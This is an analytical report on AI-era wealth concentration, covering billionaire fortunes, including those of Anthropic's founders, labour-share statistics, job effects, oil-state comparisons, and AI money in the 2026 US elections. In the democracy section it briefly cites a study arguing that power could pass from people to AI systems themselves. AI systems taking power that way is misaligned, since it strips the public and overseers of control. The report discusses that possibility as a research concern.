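Sloan reports that the tech billionaires on Bloomberg's index together gained $845 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while everyone else on it together lost $62 billion. Musk alone gained $310 billion. By the end of September, tech billionaires were about a fifth of the 500 people on the index but held 36% of the wealth. The $845 billion includes gains from online shopping, advertising and satellites as well as AI.

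Jensen Huang's fortune is a clearer example of AI wealth, since it comes mostly from shares in Nvidia. It stood at $133 billion after falling in November. Michael Dell's company sells servers for data centres, and his fortune rose by 81% in nine months, to $254 billion. It had fallen to $214 billion by 12 November, and Forbes recorded a further drop that month.

Larry Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle, which rents out computing power. In September 2025 Oracle announced rapid growth in its AI cloud business, and his fortune rose by $89 billion in one day, briefly making him the richest person in the world. By 12 November 2026 he had $171 billion, $115 billion less than a year earlier. Forbes estimated his fortune at $150 billion on 1 December, according to Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026). AI spending kept growing as his fortune fell, so a large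 stake in an AI supplier does not guarantee a growing fortune. Trammell and Patel's models, in which the rich get further ahead because they earn higher returns, describe an average, and individual fortunes can still fall as Ellison's did.

### The founders of Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders became billionaires in March 2025, when investors valued the company at $61.5 billion. In October 2026 each owned about 240 million shares, worth around $14 billion, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November, which brought each founder's fortune to about $24 billion. The founders' holdings had barely changed since October, so almost all of the gain came from the higher price public investors were willing to pay.

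Little of this money was in cash. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the flotation, just over 1% of the total, and cannot sell more for up to a year. They have promised to give most of their shares away, though the promise is not legally binding.

Anthropic's fortunes are almost entirely due to AI, and unusually many people share them. Together the founders had $166 billion on the first day, which would put a single owner among the world's ten richest people. IBTimes UK's *From OpenAI Rebels to $171 Billion Fortunes* (2026) cites a report that at least 400 early employees have $100 million or more each, or at least another $40 billion in total. Across San Francisco's AI startups, founders and employees hold more than $1.2 trillion in shares, according to Sloan, much of it in private companies. An AI boom can therefore create thousands of very rich people without creating another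 trillionaire. They are still a tiny part of the population, but it is harder for a few thousand people to act together than for one person to act alone.

### China's largest AI fortunes

The 2026 Forbes list had 610 billionaires from China, including Hong Kong, and 989 from the United States (Okaz (2026)), but nobody in China is close to as rich as the richest Americans. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, was 26th in the world with $69.3 billion, according to Scripps News (2026). Musk had twelve times as much on the same list. Between 25 November and 3 December, his fortune grew by $89 billion, more than Zhang's entire fortune in March.

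Zhang is also only partly an AI billionaire, because ByteDance made its money from video apps and advertising. The founders of two companies that develop AI models, Yan Junjie of MiniMax and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, joined Bloomberg's 500 in 2026. So did the owners of several suppliers, including Suzhou TFC Optical Communication and Suzhou Dongshan Precision Manufacturing. Bloomberg links the rise of these two suppliers' owners to China's effort to do without foreign technology. If that is right, the rivalry with the United States has helped create private fortunes in China.

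The Chinese state can stop a rich founder from becoming powerful, and it has done so publicly. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market launch of Jack Ma's payments company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. The launch would have raised about $34 billion, a record at the time. Ma had recently criticised the regulators in a speech. In January 2023, Ant announced changes that cut his voting rights from more than half to about 6%. He lost control of the company but remained a billionaire.

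It is hard to tell how much this explains the gap with the United States. Fear of regulators may lower the price of Chinese technology shares and discourage founders from building a visible personal empire. But China's leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, and many of them give their models away, so they might be worth far less than the American companies even under a more permissive government. The state's attitude can also change when it needs the founders. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited both Ma and Liang to a meeting with business leaders.

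Smaller private fortunes may not make power much less concentrated. A government that can decide who controls a company can also use that company's AI. China limits the influence of private wealth by increasing the influence of the Communist Party, which Amodei considers the greater danger.

### The richest few and the richest 1%

Rich lists cover too few people to give a good picture of overall inequality. Federal Reserve data, reported in IBTimes UK's *One Man vs. 165 Million Americans* (2026), show that the richest 1% of American households own about 31% of household wealth, the richest 10% own more than two-thirds, and the poorer half own 2.5%, a share that has barely changed in decades. The richest 1% owned 40% of stocks and mutual funds in 2002 and about half in 2026.

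The article's claim that Musk has about as much wealth as 165 million Americans combined, nearly half the population, does not fit its own data. If households own more than $150 trillion, then 2.5% of that is at least $3.75 trillion, around four times Musk's fortune. He does have as much as a very large number of poor Americans combined, partly because many people's debts cancel out what others own, but that number is smaller than the article claims.

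Most of the wealth of the top 1% belongs to people who are not billionaires. The top 1% own 31% of the country's more than $150 trillion in wealth, or at least $46 trillion. America's 989 billionaires had $8.4 trillion in March, less than a fifth of that. Musk lost more than $600 billion between June and August. If everyone else's wealth had stayed the same, his loss would have reduced the top 1%'s share by only about 0.3 percentage points.

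A country could therefore become less unequal by most measures while a few people at the top became much richer, or the reverse. The poorer half's share is the main figure to watch for living standards, while the largest fortunes matter more for whether a private individual could rival a government.

### Whether the gains are real

Sceptics can point out that these fortunes exist mainly on paper and might vanish if AI turns out to be a bubble. At its offer price, SpaceX was worth about 95 times its 2025 revenue, and Anthropic's valuation in May was about 20 times its sales. Amodei's example used a multiple of ten. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) notes that SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and that 200 companies in the S&P 500 had more revenue.

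Musk also couldn't turn $902 billion of assets into $902 billion of cash. If he tried to sell his shares quickly, the price would fall because there would be too few buyers and investors would wonder why he was selling. He could borrow against the shares instead, but a wealth adviser told Fortune (2026) that this is also risky, since lenders can demand repayment or more collateral when the shares fall.

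The objection is a good reason not to treat any one day's figure as a measure of what a person could spend, but a weaker reason to dismiss the fortunes. Musk could do a great deal with a small part of his wealth, and a loan equal to 5% of it would be $45 billion. High share prices also give companies real resources. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion from its flotation and kept that money when the shares later fell, and it bought xAI with its own shares.

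A crash would not necessarily change who is richest either. If SpaceX's shares fell to Morningstar's $63, Musk's stake would be worth about $300 billion. With his other companies at their October values, he would have around $470 billion, still more than Bezos. Tesla would probably fall too, which would lower that total. But he has lost almost half of his peak fortune before and remained the richest person in the world.

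### Whether founders have earned it

Defenders of large fortunes argue that founders become rich by making things other people want. Starlink's subscribers doubled between 2024 and 2025, and presumably they thought the service was worth the price. Adeo Ressi, who shared a college house with Musk, offers a different defense. He told the New York Times that Musk is "amassing resources to do things", such as settling other planets, rather than to live in luxury.

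The first argument is right that a fortune made by selling something useful does not have to come at anyone else's expense. But a founder's net worth does not measure the benefit to customers, because it depends on how much of the company the founder has kept and on the profits investors expect. Those profits can be high because the product is good or because customers have no alternative.

SpaceX and Anthropic were each worth around $2 trillion after their first day of trading, yet Musk's SpaceX shares were worth about $715 billion at the opening price, and each Anthropic founder's stake about $24 billion. If investors judged the companies' prospects correctly, the two produced roughly similar value for their shareholders. It is hard to argue that Musk personally contributed thirty times as much as each of Anthropic's founders. Musk kept about 38% of his company, while Anthropic's founders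 shared theirs with one another, their employees and the investors who paid for its computing power.

Ressi may be right about Musk's motives, but his argument makes the concentration of power look more serious. A billionaire who saves money for large projects can decide, without asking anyone, which technologies receive hundreds of billions of dollars, while one who spends it on yachts has little effect on other people. Musk also has unusually firm control over SpaceX, and the ratings firm MSCI gave the company's governance its lowest possible grade.

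## Data on whether AI is already shifting income to owners

The fortunes of AI founders depend mostly on the future profits that investors expect. If AI is already moving income from workers to owners, this should also appear in records of what people and companies earn now.

### The American labour share

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures the labour share as the percentage of the value of nonfarm businesses' output that goes to workers in pay and benefits. It was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was about 63% for much of the period after the Second World War, and most of the fall has come since 2000.

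FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), the official data series, puts the labour share 1.6% lower than a year earlier, a drop of about 0.9 percentage points. Productivity rose 2.1% over that year while hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation, and this difference accounts for about two-thirds of the drop. The rest arose because the prices businesses charged rose faster than consumer prices. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

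Figures for a single quarter are unreliable because the BLS may revise them. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports that the BLS first put the second-quarter share at 52.8%. The BLS must have revised that figure upwards since, because otherwise 53.0% would not be a record low.

A Commerce Department measure covers the whole economy. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which they get less than half. Corporate profits before tax were a record 13.2% of that income, up from 9% in the year before the pandemic.

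It would be a mistake to assume that owners received everything workers did not. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income*, divided up each dollar of gross domestic income for the second quarter of 2026:

| Where the dollar went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | 50.4 |
| Profits after tax, interest and rent | nearly 17 |
| Owners of unincorporated businesses | 6.7 |
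| Replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software | nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production, imports and company profits | 9.8 |

The second row includes 3.6 cents of rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. The third row mixes pay for the owners' work with a return on their investment. The BLS separates the two by assuming that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay for their work as the average employee. DiSalvo and York estimate that this method now counts about half of self-employed people's income as capital income, up from less than a fifth in 1990.

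Excluding depreciation and taxes, employees receive 68.3% of private income, close to the 69% of the late 1940s and below the 75% of the 1970s. DiSalvo and York conclude that the labour share rose and then returned to about where it started. But unincorporated businesses, many of them farms, earned 18% of income in the late 1940s and earn 9.1% now. If most of that income is pay for work, as DiSalvo and York think likely, the labour share could have fallen from as much as 87% to 77%. Their figures also show the capital share rising from 17% in 2000 to at least 22.6% now. They have a stronger case that AI did not cause this rise, because the largest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

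Tax avoidance distorts the trend too. Many doctors, lawyers and financiers have reorganised their firms so that their earnings count as business profits. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein cites an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that this explains about a third of the decline in the corporate labour share. Pay in shares causes a different problem. If an engineer receives shares worth $100,000 and they rise to $1 million, statisticians count the $100,000 as pay but leave the other $900,000 out of national income.

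ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* objects that companies reinvested most of their extra profits. Dividends and interest from private companies grew 52% between early 2015 and early 2026, while household and government income grew 72%. Reinvestment affects how much shareholders can spend today, but the reinvested profits still belong to them and usually make their shares more valuable.

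All these figures are American, so they cannot show whether Chinese workers are losing ground as well.

### Older explanations for the fall

Economists were explaining the decline in the labour share long before generative AI. David Autor and colleagues argued in 2020 that highly productive "superstar" firms were winning customers from firms that spent more of their revenue on wages. This can lower the national labour share even if every firm keeps spending the same share of its revenue on wages.

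Jan De Loecker and colleagues estimated, also in 2020, that the average markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61%. The markup is the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, so something that costs $1 to make would sell for $1.61 instead of $1.21. Part of the markup pays for research and other fixed costs, so it is not all profit.

Akimitsu discusses these findings alongside work by Simcha Barkai, who found that wages and the cost of using capital both fell as shares of income, while pure profits rose. That pattern suggests market power more than machines replacing people. Other economists doubt that competition weakened so much. Benkard and colleagues (2026) found that concentration in the typical narrowly defined product market fell between 1994 and 2019.

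The latest decline in labor's share of income looks fairly similar to earlier ones. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the fall between 2019 and 2024 came from changes within industries, not from a shift towards industries that employ fewer people. The same was true around the two previous recessions. However, its 14 industries are broad enough to hide a shift from ordinary firms to superstar firms, and its industry analysis ends before AI agents became widely useful.

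AI could be helping to shift income to owners without destroying jobs. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis told a reporter for an article in Hindustan Times that AI can do tasks that highly paid people used to do. A computer science graduate might still find work, but at a lower salary than they had hoped.

### Jobs and pay

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a study of US payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. After the release of ChatGPT, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Employment of older workers in exposed jobs held steady or rose.

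The same review describes two studies that point the other way. Bharat Chandar compared occupations more and less exposed to AI in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, and found no systematic difference in employment. This is compatible with the payroll result, because workers in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's Danish study challenges that result more directly. They compared changes in employment where AI was and was not in use, and found that adoption was not the main reason for the decline in jobs for young people.

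The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline in AI-exposed jobs to AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the decline began before ChatGPT was released. One possible explanation is that exposed occupations include many technology jobs, and technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by comparing the same occupation in different industries. If AI is responsible, jobs that consist mostly of carrying out tasks should shrink more where companies use more AI. Across broad sectors, they did between 2022 and 2025. But sectors that adopt AI also adopt other digital technology, which could explain the result, and among narrower industries the relationship was weak enough to be chance.

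AI's effects are easier to see in freelance work, where customers can switch to AI without dismissing anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

*Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026), a RAND dissertation, found that occupations more exposed to AI gained jobs faster between 2005 and 2023, with little change in average wages. Most of that period came before generative AI, so the result reflects older software more than generative AI. The dissertation's interviews in hospitals may be more relevant. AI had taken over the simple cases that new medical coders, who classify treatments for billing, used to learn from. Hospitals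 could therefore train fewer experts even as they need more.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap came from companies not hiring, which may be why unemployment has not risen much.

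The size of the gap depends heavily on the growth rate assumed for the trend. Levanon's earlier *Three Million Missing Jobs* estimated a gap twice as large by assuming that employment in finance, information and business services would keep growing at 1.9% a year, as it did from 2015 to 2019. Assuming 1.5% instead would have made that gap about a million jobs smaller.

Neither estimate identifies the cause. The Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026) mentions pandemic overhiring, simpler operations and automation as possible causes. A Burning Glass analysis in the Greek newspaper Imera finds that employment in these industries has fallen by about 2% since late 2022 while output has grown by 16%, so demand for the work has not collapsed. Each worker now produces about 18% more, which could be the result of successful automation or of companies cutting staff they never needed.

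### Who keeps the profits

Much of the money spent on AI currently goes to Nvidia. Its quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). About 93% of that revenue came from data centres. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue.

Four such quarters would bring in $261 billion, or about 0.8% of America's gross domestic income. Corporate profits' share of that income has risen by about four percentage points since before the pandemic, so Nvidia alone might account for up to a fifth of the rise. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's figure is after tax and includes profits earned abroad.

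Nvidia's profits come mostly from other technology companies' investment. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* cites estimates that capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers will rise from $380 billion in 2025 to $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. When one of them buys a $30,000 chip, Nvidia might record a $17,000 profit immediately. If the buyer spreads the cost over five years, it records a $6,000 expense in the first year. The two companies' combined profits rise by $11,000 that year even if nobody pays to use the chip. Over the full five years, they lose a combined $13,000 unless customers pay to use it. A boom in capital spending can therefore raise profits for a while even if AI replaces no workers.

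The companies that develop models are keeping much less. OpenAI and Anthropic together still run at a loss, and some of what they spend goes to well-paid staff. Anthropic advertised a job writing for its executives that pays $295,000 to $345,000 a year.

Customers have gained from falling prices for models of a given quality, but the gains are hard to see in their accounts. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that companies that had adopted AI more deeply did not consistently earn more revenue per employee. AI may not have made them much more productive yet. It may also have raised productivity while competition forced them to pass on the savings in lower prices, which would keep revenue per employee from rising much.

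### Whether slow adoption only delays the shift

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites a Census survey in which only 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, though these firms employed 32% of workers. In July 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve found limited signs that AI had broadly transformed output or jobs, even though financial markets had reacted strongly to news about it.

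Slow adoption can change who benefits from AI, even if it only delays the shift of income to owners. The shift will probably still happen for tasks AI can do well, because firms that use machines to do a job more cheaply will eventually undercut firms that do not. But over 20 years, many workers would retire instead of losing their jobs, competitors could challenge Nvidia, and governments could change their taxes. Shareholders do not have to wait for offices to reorganise, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect higher profits. Wealth can therefore become more concentrated years before the labour share moves.

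### Signs that capital had replaced labour

Evidence that capital and labour had become gross substitutes would be stronger if capital per worker grew quickly, the capital share rose with it, and economic growth accelerated while people worked no more hours. A falling labour share or high returns on capital would be weaker evidence, because market power can cause either. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) quotes an analysis that found unusually high returns on capital in early 2026, but monopolies earn high returns too.

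The economist William Nordhaus proposed six such tests in 2021. Trammell, Brynjolfsson and Connacher Murphy adapted three of them and added others for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). They left out direct estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which are hard to keep current. They also left out the ratio of capital to output, because very productive machines could eventually lower it. Their verdicts in July 2026 were:

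| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity and overall efficiency; energy use; two network-adjusted capital shares |

The label "strong" is generous for the capital share, because the researchers compare each indicator with its trend value for 2010. A share that keeps rising at its old rate can therefore pass the test, and they report that the capital share has kept rising at that rate. They see no decisive evidence of transformation overall.

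The network-adjusted capital share is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital along the whole supply chain. Suppose a robot sells for $100, and its maker pays $30 in wages, keeps $30 for its owners and spends $40 on parts. If the parts supplier divides its $40 equally between workers and owners, owners receive $50 in total, so the robot's network-adjusted capital share is 50%. The measure can be used to test the idea of machines that build machines, because at 100% machines could reproduce without any paid human work.

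Capital's share of income in electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier this century. High chip prices could raise the electronics share without any new automation, because Nvidia's profits count as capital income. A sustained rise while chipmakers' profit margins were shrinking would be much better evidence that machines were replacing the workers who make electronics.

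## Evidence on whether concentrated wealth weakens democracy

If machines eventually replace most workers, people could lose political influence along with their wages. According to one well-known account, rulers accepted democracy because they needed the people they ruled.

### Leverage from work and taxes

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed this account in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a rich elite governs and a poor majority can threaten to revolt. The elite could promise to spend more on the poor, but it could break that promise once the threat of revolt had passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable because they can then set future taxes themselves. The elite accepts democracy when it would lose more by repressing the poor.

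Industrialisation made it harder to repress workers, because they gathered in cities, where they could organise, and could shut down a factory by striking. It also gave the rich less reason to fear democracy, because voters could not divide up a factory as easily as an estate, and factory owners benefited from public schools.

Automation could reverse both changes. Suppose repression would cost the rich 20% of their income in lost production, while a democracy would tax away 15%. The rich would then do better to concede the vote. But if automated police and factories cut the cost of repression to 5%, and voters without wages demanded 40% in tax, the rich would do better to refuse the vote or take it back.

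*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, and adds that governments also rely on most people obeying the law without being forced to. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government would lose much less by ignoring the public. The public could lose power without anyone planning a coup, and elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to write laws that few voters understood. Kulveit and colleagues also think power could pass to the AI systems themselves instead of to a few rich people.

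Trammell and Patel accept that workers might lose their economic importance, but they doubt that this would have to end democracy. People can also have power through their ability to cause damage, and AI may give more of them that ability, for example by helping them make biological weapons. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now have to get from the gym. Societies might similarly have to find a deliberate way to keep power widely shared.

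The ability to cause damage seems a poor replacement for the ability to strike. A strike needs many people to agree, whereas a threat to release a virus gives power to whoever is most reckless. Such a threat also gives the government a good reason to watch everyone. Trammell and Patel argue more convincingly that voters in countries that are still democratic when automation arrives could redistribute income more easily than they can now, because high pay would no longer be needed to encourage hard work. Retired people already do little paid work, yet elected governments are wary of cutting their pensions.

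### States that live on oil

Oil can pay for a government while employing very few people, so oil states are the nearest historical parallel to wealth from AI. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each government from 0 to 10 for democracy. Greater reliance on oil exports predicted a lower score five years later, after allowing for income, religion and the country's earlier score. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points.

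The effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people with no oil exports began to export $10 billion of oil a year:

| Income per person before the discovery | Predicted change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

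Ross also tested explanations for oil's effect. When he controlled for the share of government revenue that came from personal, corporate and sales taxes, the estimated effect fell by 17%. Controlling for military spending reduced it by 6%. These rough tests suggest that a government's reduced need to tax its citizens, the explanation closest to the argument about AI, accounts for only a small part of oil's effect. The effect shrank by about 60% when he controlled for other distinctive features of the Arabian Peninsula.

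Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged such findings in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states may differ from other countries in lasting ways, such as their colonial history, that a comparison between countries cannot fully capture. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data from 1800 to 2006 to test whether each country became less democratic as its own resource income rose. They found no general tendency for countries to do so.

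Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profits and oil had little effect on democracy. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. This change didn't show up in Haber and Menaldo's results because their data covered two centuries, and no country produced much oil per person before 1918 and only four did in 1949. Lall, who used statistical methods to fill gaps in the data, also found a harmful effect after the nationalisations.

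If oil money keeps autocrats in power, losing it should weaken them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the general trend among these countries. Pro-democracy protests became more common as government revenue fell. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of countries with and without oil, because the scores had shown no unusual trend before the peak. Some other event around the time of the peak could still explain the rise. The countries also remained much less democratic than those without oil.

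*Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, by Schmoll and Swenson, reports that political scientists still disagree about whether a general "resource curse" exists, but it finds substantial evidence that large oil revenues stabilise authoritarian governments. There is much less evidence that oil destroys established democracies. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, found that even Guyana's enormous recent oil discovery had not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it is more likely to strengthen the Chinese Communist Party than to end elections in the United States.

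The comparison with oil also depends on who receives the money. Oil became a political problem when governments began to collect the profits, but private companies collect most of the profits from AI. A government that took over those companies would be more like an oil state, so public ownership is safest where voters already control the government, as they did in Norway before it found oil.

Oil states have also differed widely in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were both very poor in the early 1970s. By 2010, child deaths had fallen from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. Their argument gives Trammell and Patel some support, since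 people who were not needed for production still got something because they might revolt. But the sultan gave Omanis hospitals and schools without giving up his power.

Oil states still need human soldiers and police. A government with automated forces might have less to fear from a revolt than the ruler of any oil state, so the record of oil states could understate the danger.

### Whose preferences American policy follows

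Rich people might also weaken democracy without ending elections, by getting the policies they want regardless of what other voters think. The best-known study of this is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

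Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. Interest groups also had a clear effect. Once Gilens and Page had accounted for affluent people's views and interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

Several findings cast doubt on newspaper reports that America was an oligarchy. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. Omar Bashir used simulated data to show that the statistical model could greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people, because the two groups' views are so closely correlated. He also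 noted that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

Gilens has replied that people have little power if they get what they want only when richer people happen to agree with them. His point about what democracy requires is reasonable, but a 53–47 split is weak evidence that the affluent dominate.

A more basic limitation is that the study doesn't measure the influence of people with trillion-dollar fortunes. A person at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which a senior engineer or a couple of teachers might earn. Ordinary surveys include too few billionaires to support conclusions about them. The study does show that blocking change is easier than achieving it, since even proposals that four in five affluent people supported failed more often than they succeeded.

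### Musk's money in two elections

Elon Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Donald Trump return to the White House. Trump won, although his opponent's campaign raised more money than his. Nobody can tell whether Musk's spending changed the result.

Musk's gains afterwards are easier to see. Trump made him a senior adviser and let him lead the Department of Government Efficiency, a new body that cut federal jobs, contracts and foreign aid. For several months Musk, who held no elected office, had great influence over agencies that regulated his companies or bought their products. He left the government in May 2025 and fell out with Trump in public the next month. Musk could not use his fortune to keep his influence, because it had depended on Trump's goodwill.

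The two men later reconciled, and Musk spent even more on the 2026 midterms. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) gives a total of $445.6 million up to 14 October. El Cronista's *Worst investment ever* (2026) gives $474 million, including donations to state campaigns. Both totals are probably too low, because some groups do not disclose their donors.

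Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. About $224 million of Musk's money went to Texas, most of it to help Ken Paxton in the Senate race, but Paxton lost by 12 percentage points in a state that Trump had won easily. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's $445 Million Midterm Bet Backfires as Democrats Sweep Texas* (2026) reports that 93% of the spending on individual races by America PAC, Musk's political committee, went to races that Republicans lost. Analysts blamed the defeats on rising prices, the Iran war and Trump's unpopularity. Musk's money may have narrowed some defeats, but it could not overcome a strong national swing against Republicans.

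Barrett (2026), in *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas*, calculates that Musk's election spending came to about 0.05% of his wealth, as if a person with $400,000 had spent $200. He can afford to lose the same amount at every election for the rest of his life.

Even the money he spent in Texas may have been a sensible gamble. The governor's office had overseen more than $1.6 billion in tax incentives for his companies, and Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the office, had campaigned against generous corporate subsidies. If $224 million raised his chance of receiving another $1.6 billion by 14 percentage points, it would have paid for itself on average. That is why someone with so much at stake might keep spending after a heavy defeat. None of this shows that his earlier donations won him those incentives, since Texas has offered them to many companies.

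### AI companies in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry was divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation, drew its money from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First's main group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

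| Network | Spending on the midterms | Candidates for Congress who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. They do not show that the group's money was more effective, because many of its candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway, and a group can always improve its record by backing likely winners.

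The two sides fought most directly over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost even though the group backing him spent more. The victory also hurt Leading the Future's funding. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million.

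Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. A large donation can also make a candidate less popular if it concerns a subject voters care about. Two-thirds of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who won partly by campaigning against data centres and technology billionaires.

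The industry's money may have more effect after the election, when fewer people are watching. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can usually block AI regulation. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries partly to influence how candidates approached AI policy. Politicians who saw what happened to Bores may decide to avoid the subject, and counting election wins and losses would not measure that effect.

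Competition between the two networks limits what either can achieve. But both depend heavily on AI wealth and promote the technology, so voters who want much less AI have no comparable source of money. Anthropic's support for regulation may be sincere, but it still gives one company unusual influence over the rules it will have to follow.

### California's vote on a billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' net worth, excluding real estate and some retirement savings. Healthcare programmes would have received 90% of the money, to replace federal funding that Congress had cut. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*.

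The tax's supporters, led by a healthcare workers' union, raised $33.5 million. One opposing committee raised more than $333 million, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, and CalMatters puts the total from wealthy opponents at $378.4 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million and moved out of the state. But the billionaire Jensen Huang of Nvidia supported the tax and told CBS News that he did not mind paying it.

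Even on the lowest estimate, the tax would have cost billionaires $30 billion. The $378.4 million that opponents spent was therefore worthwhile for billionaires as a group if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by only 1.3 percentage points. Far more people would have gained from better-funded hospitals, but each had much less at stake.

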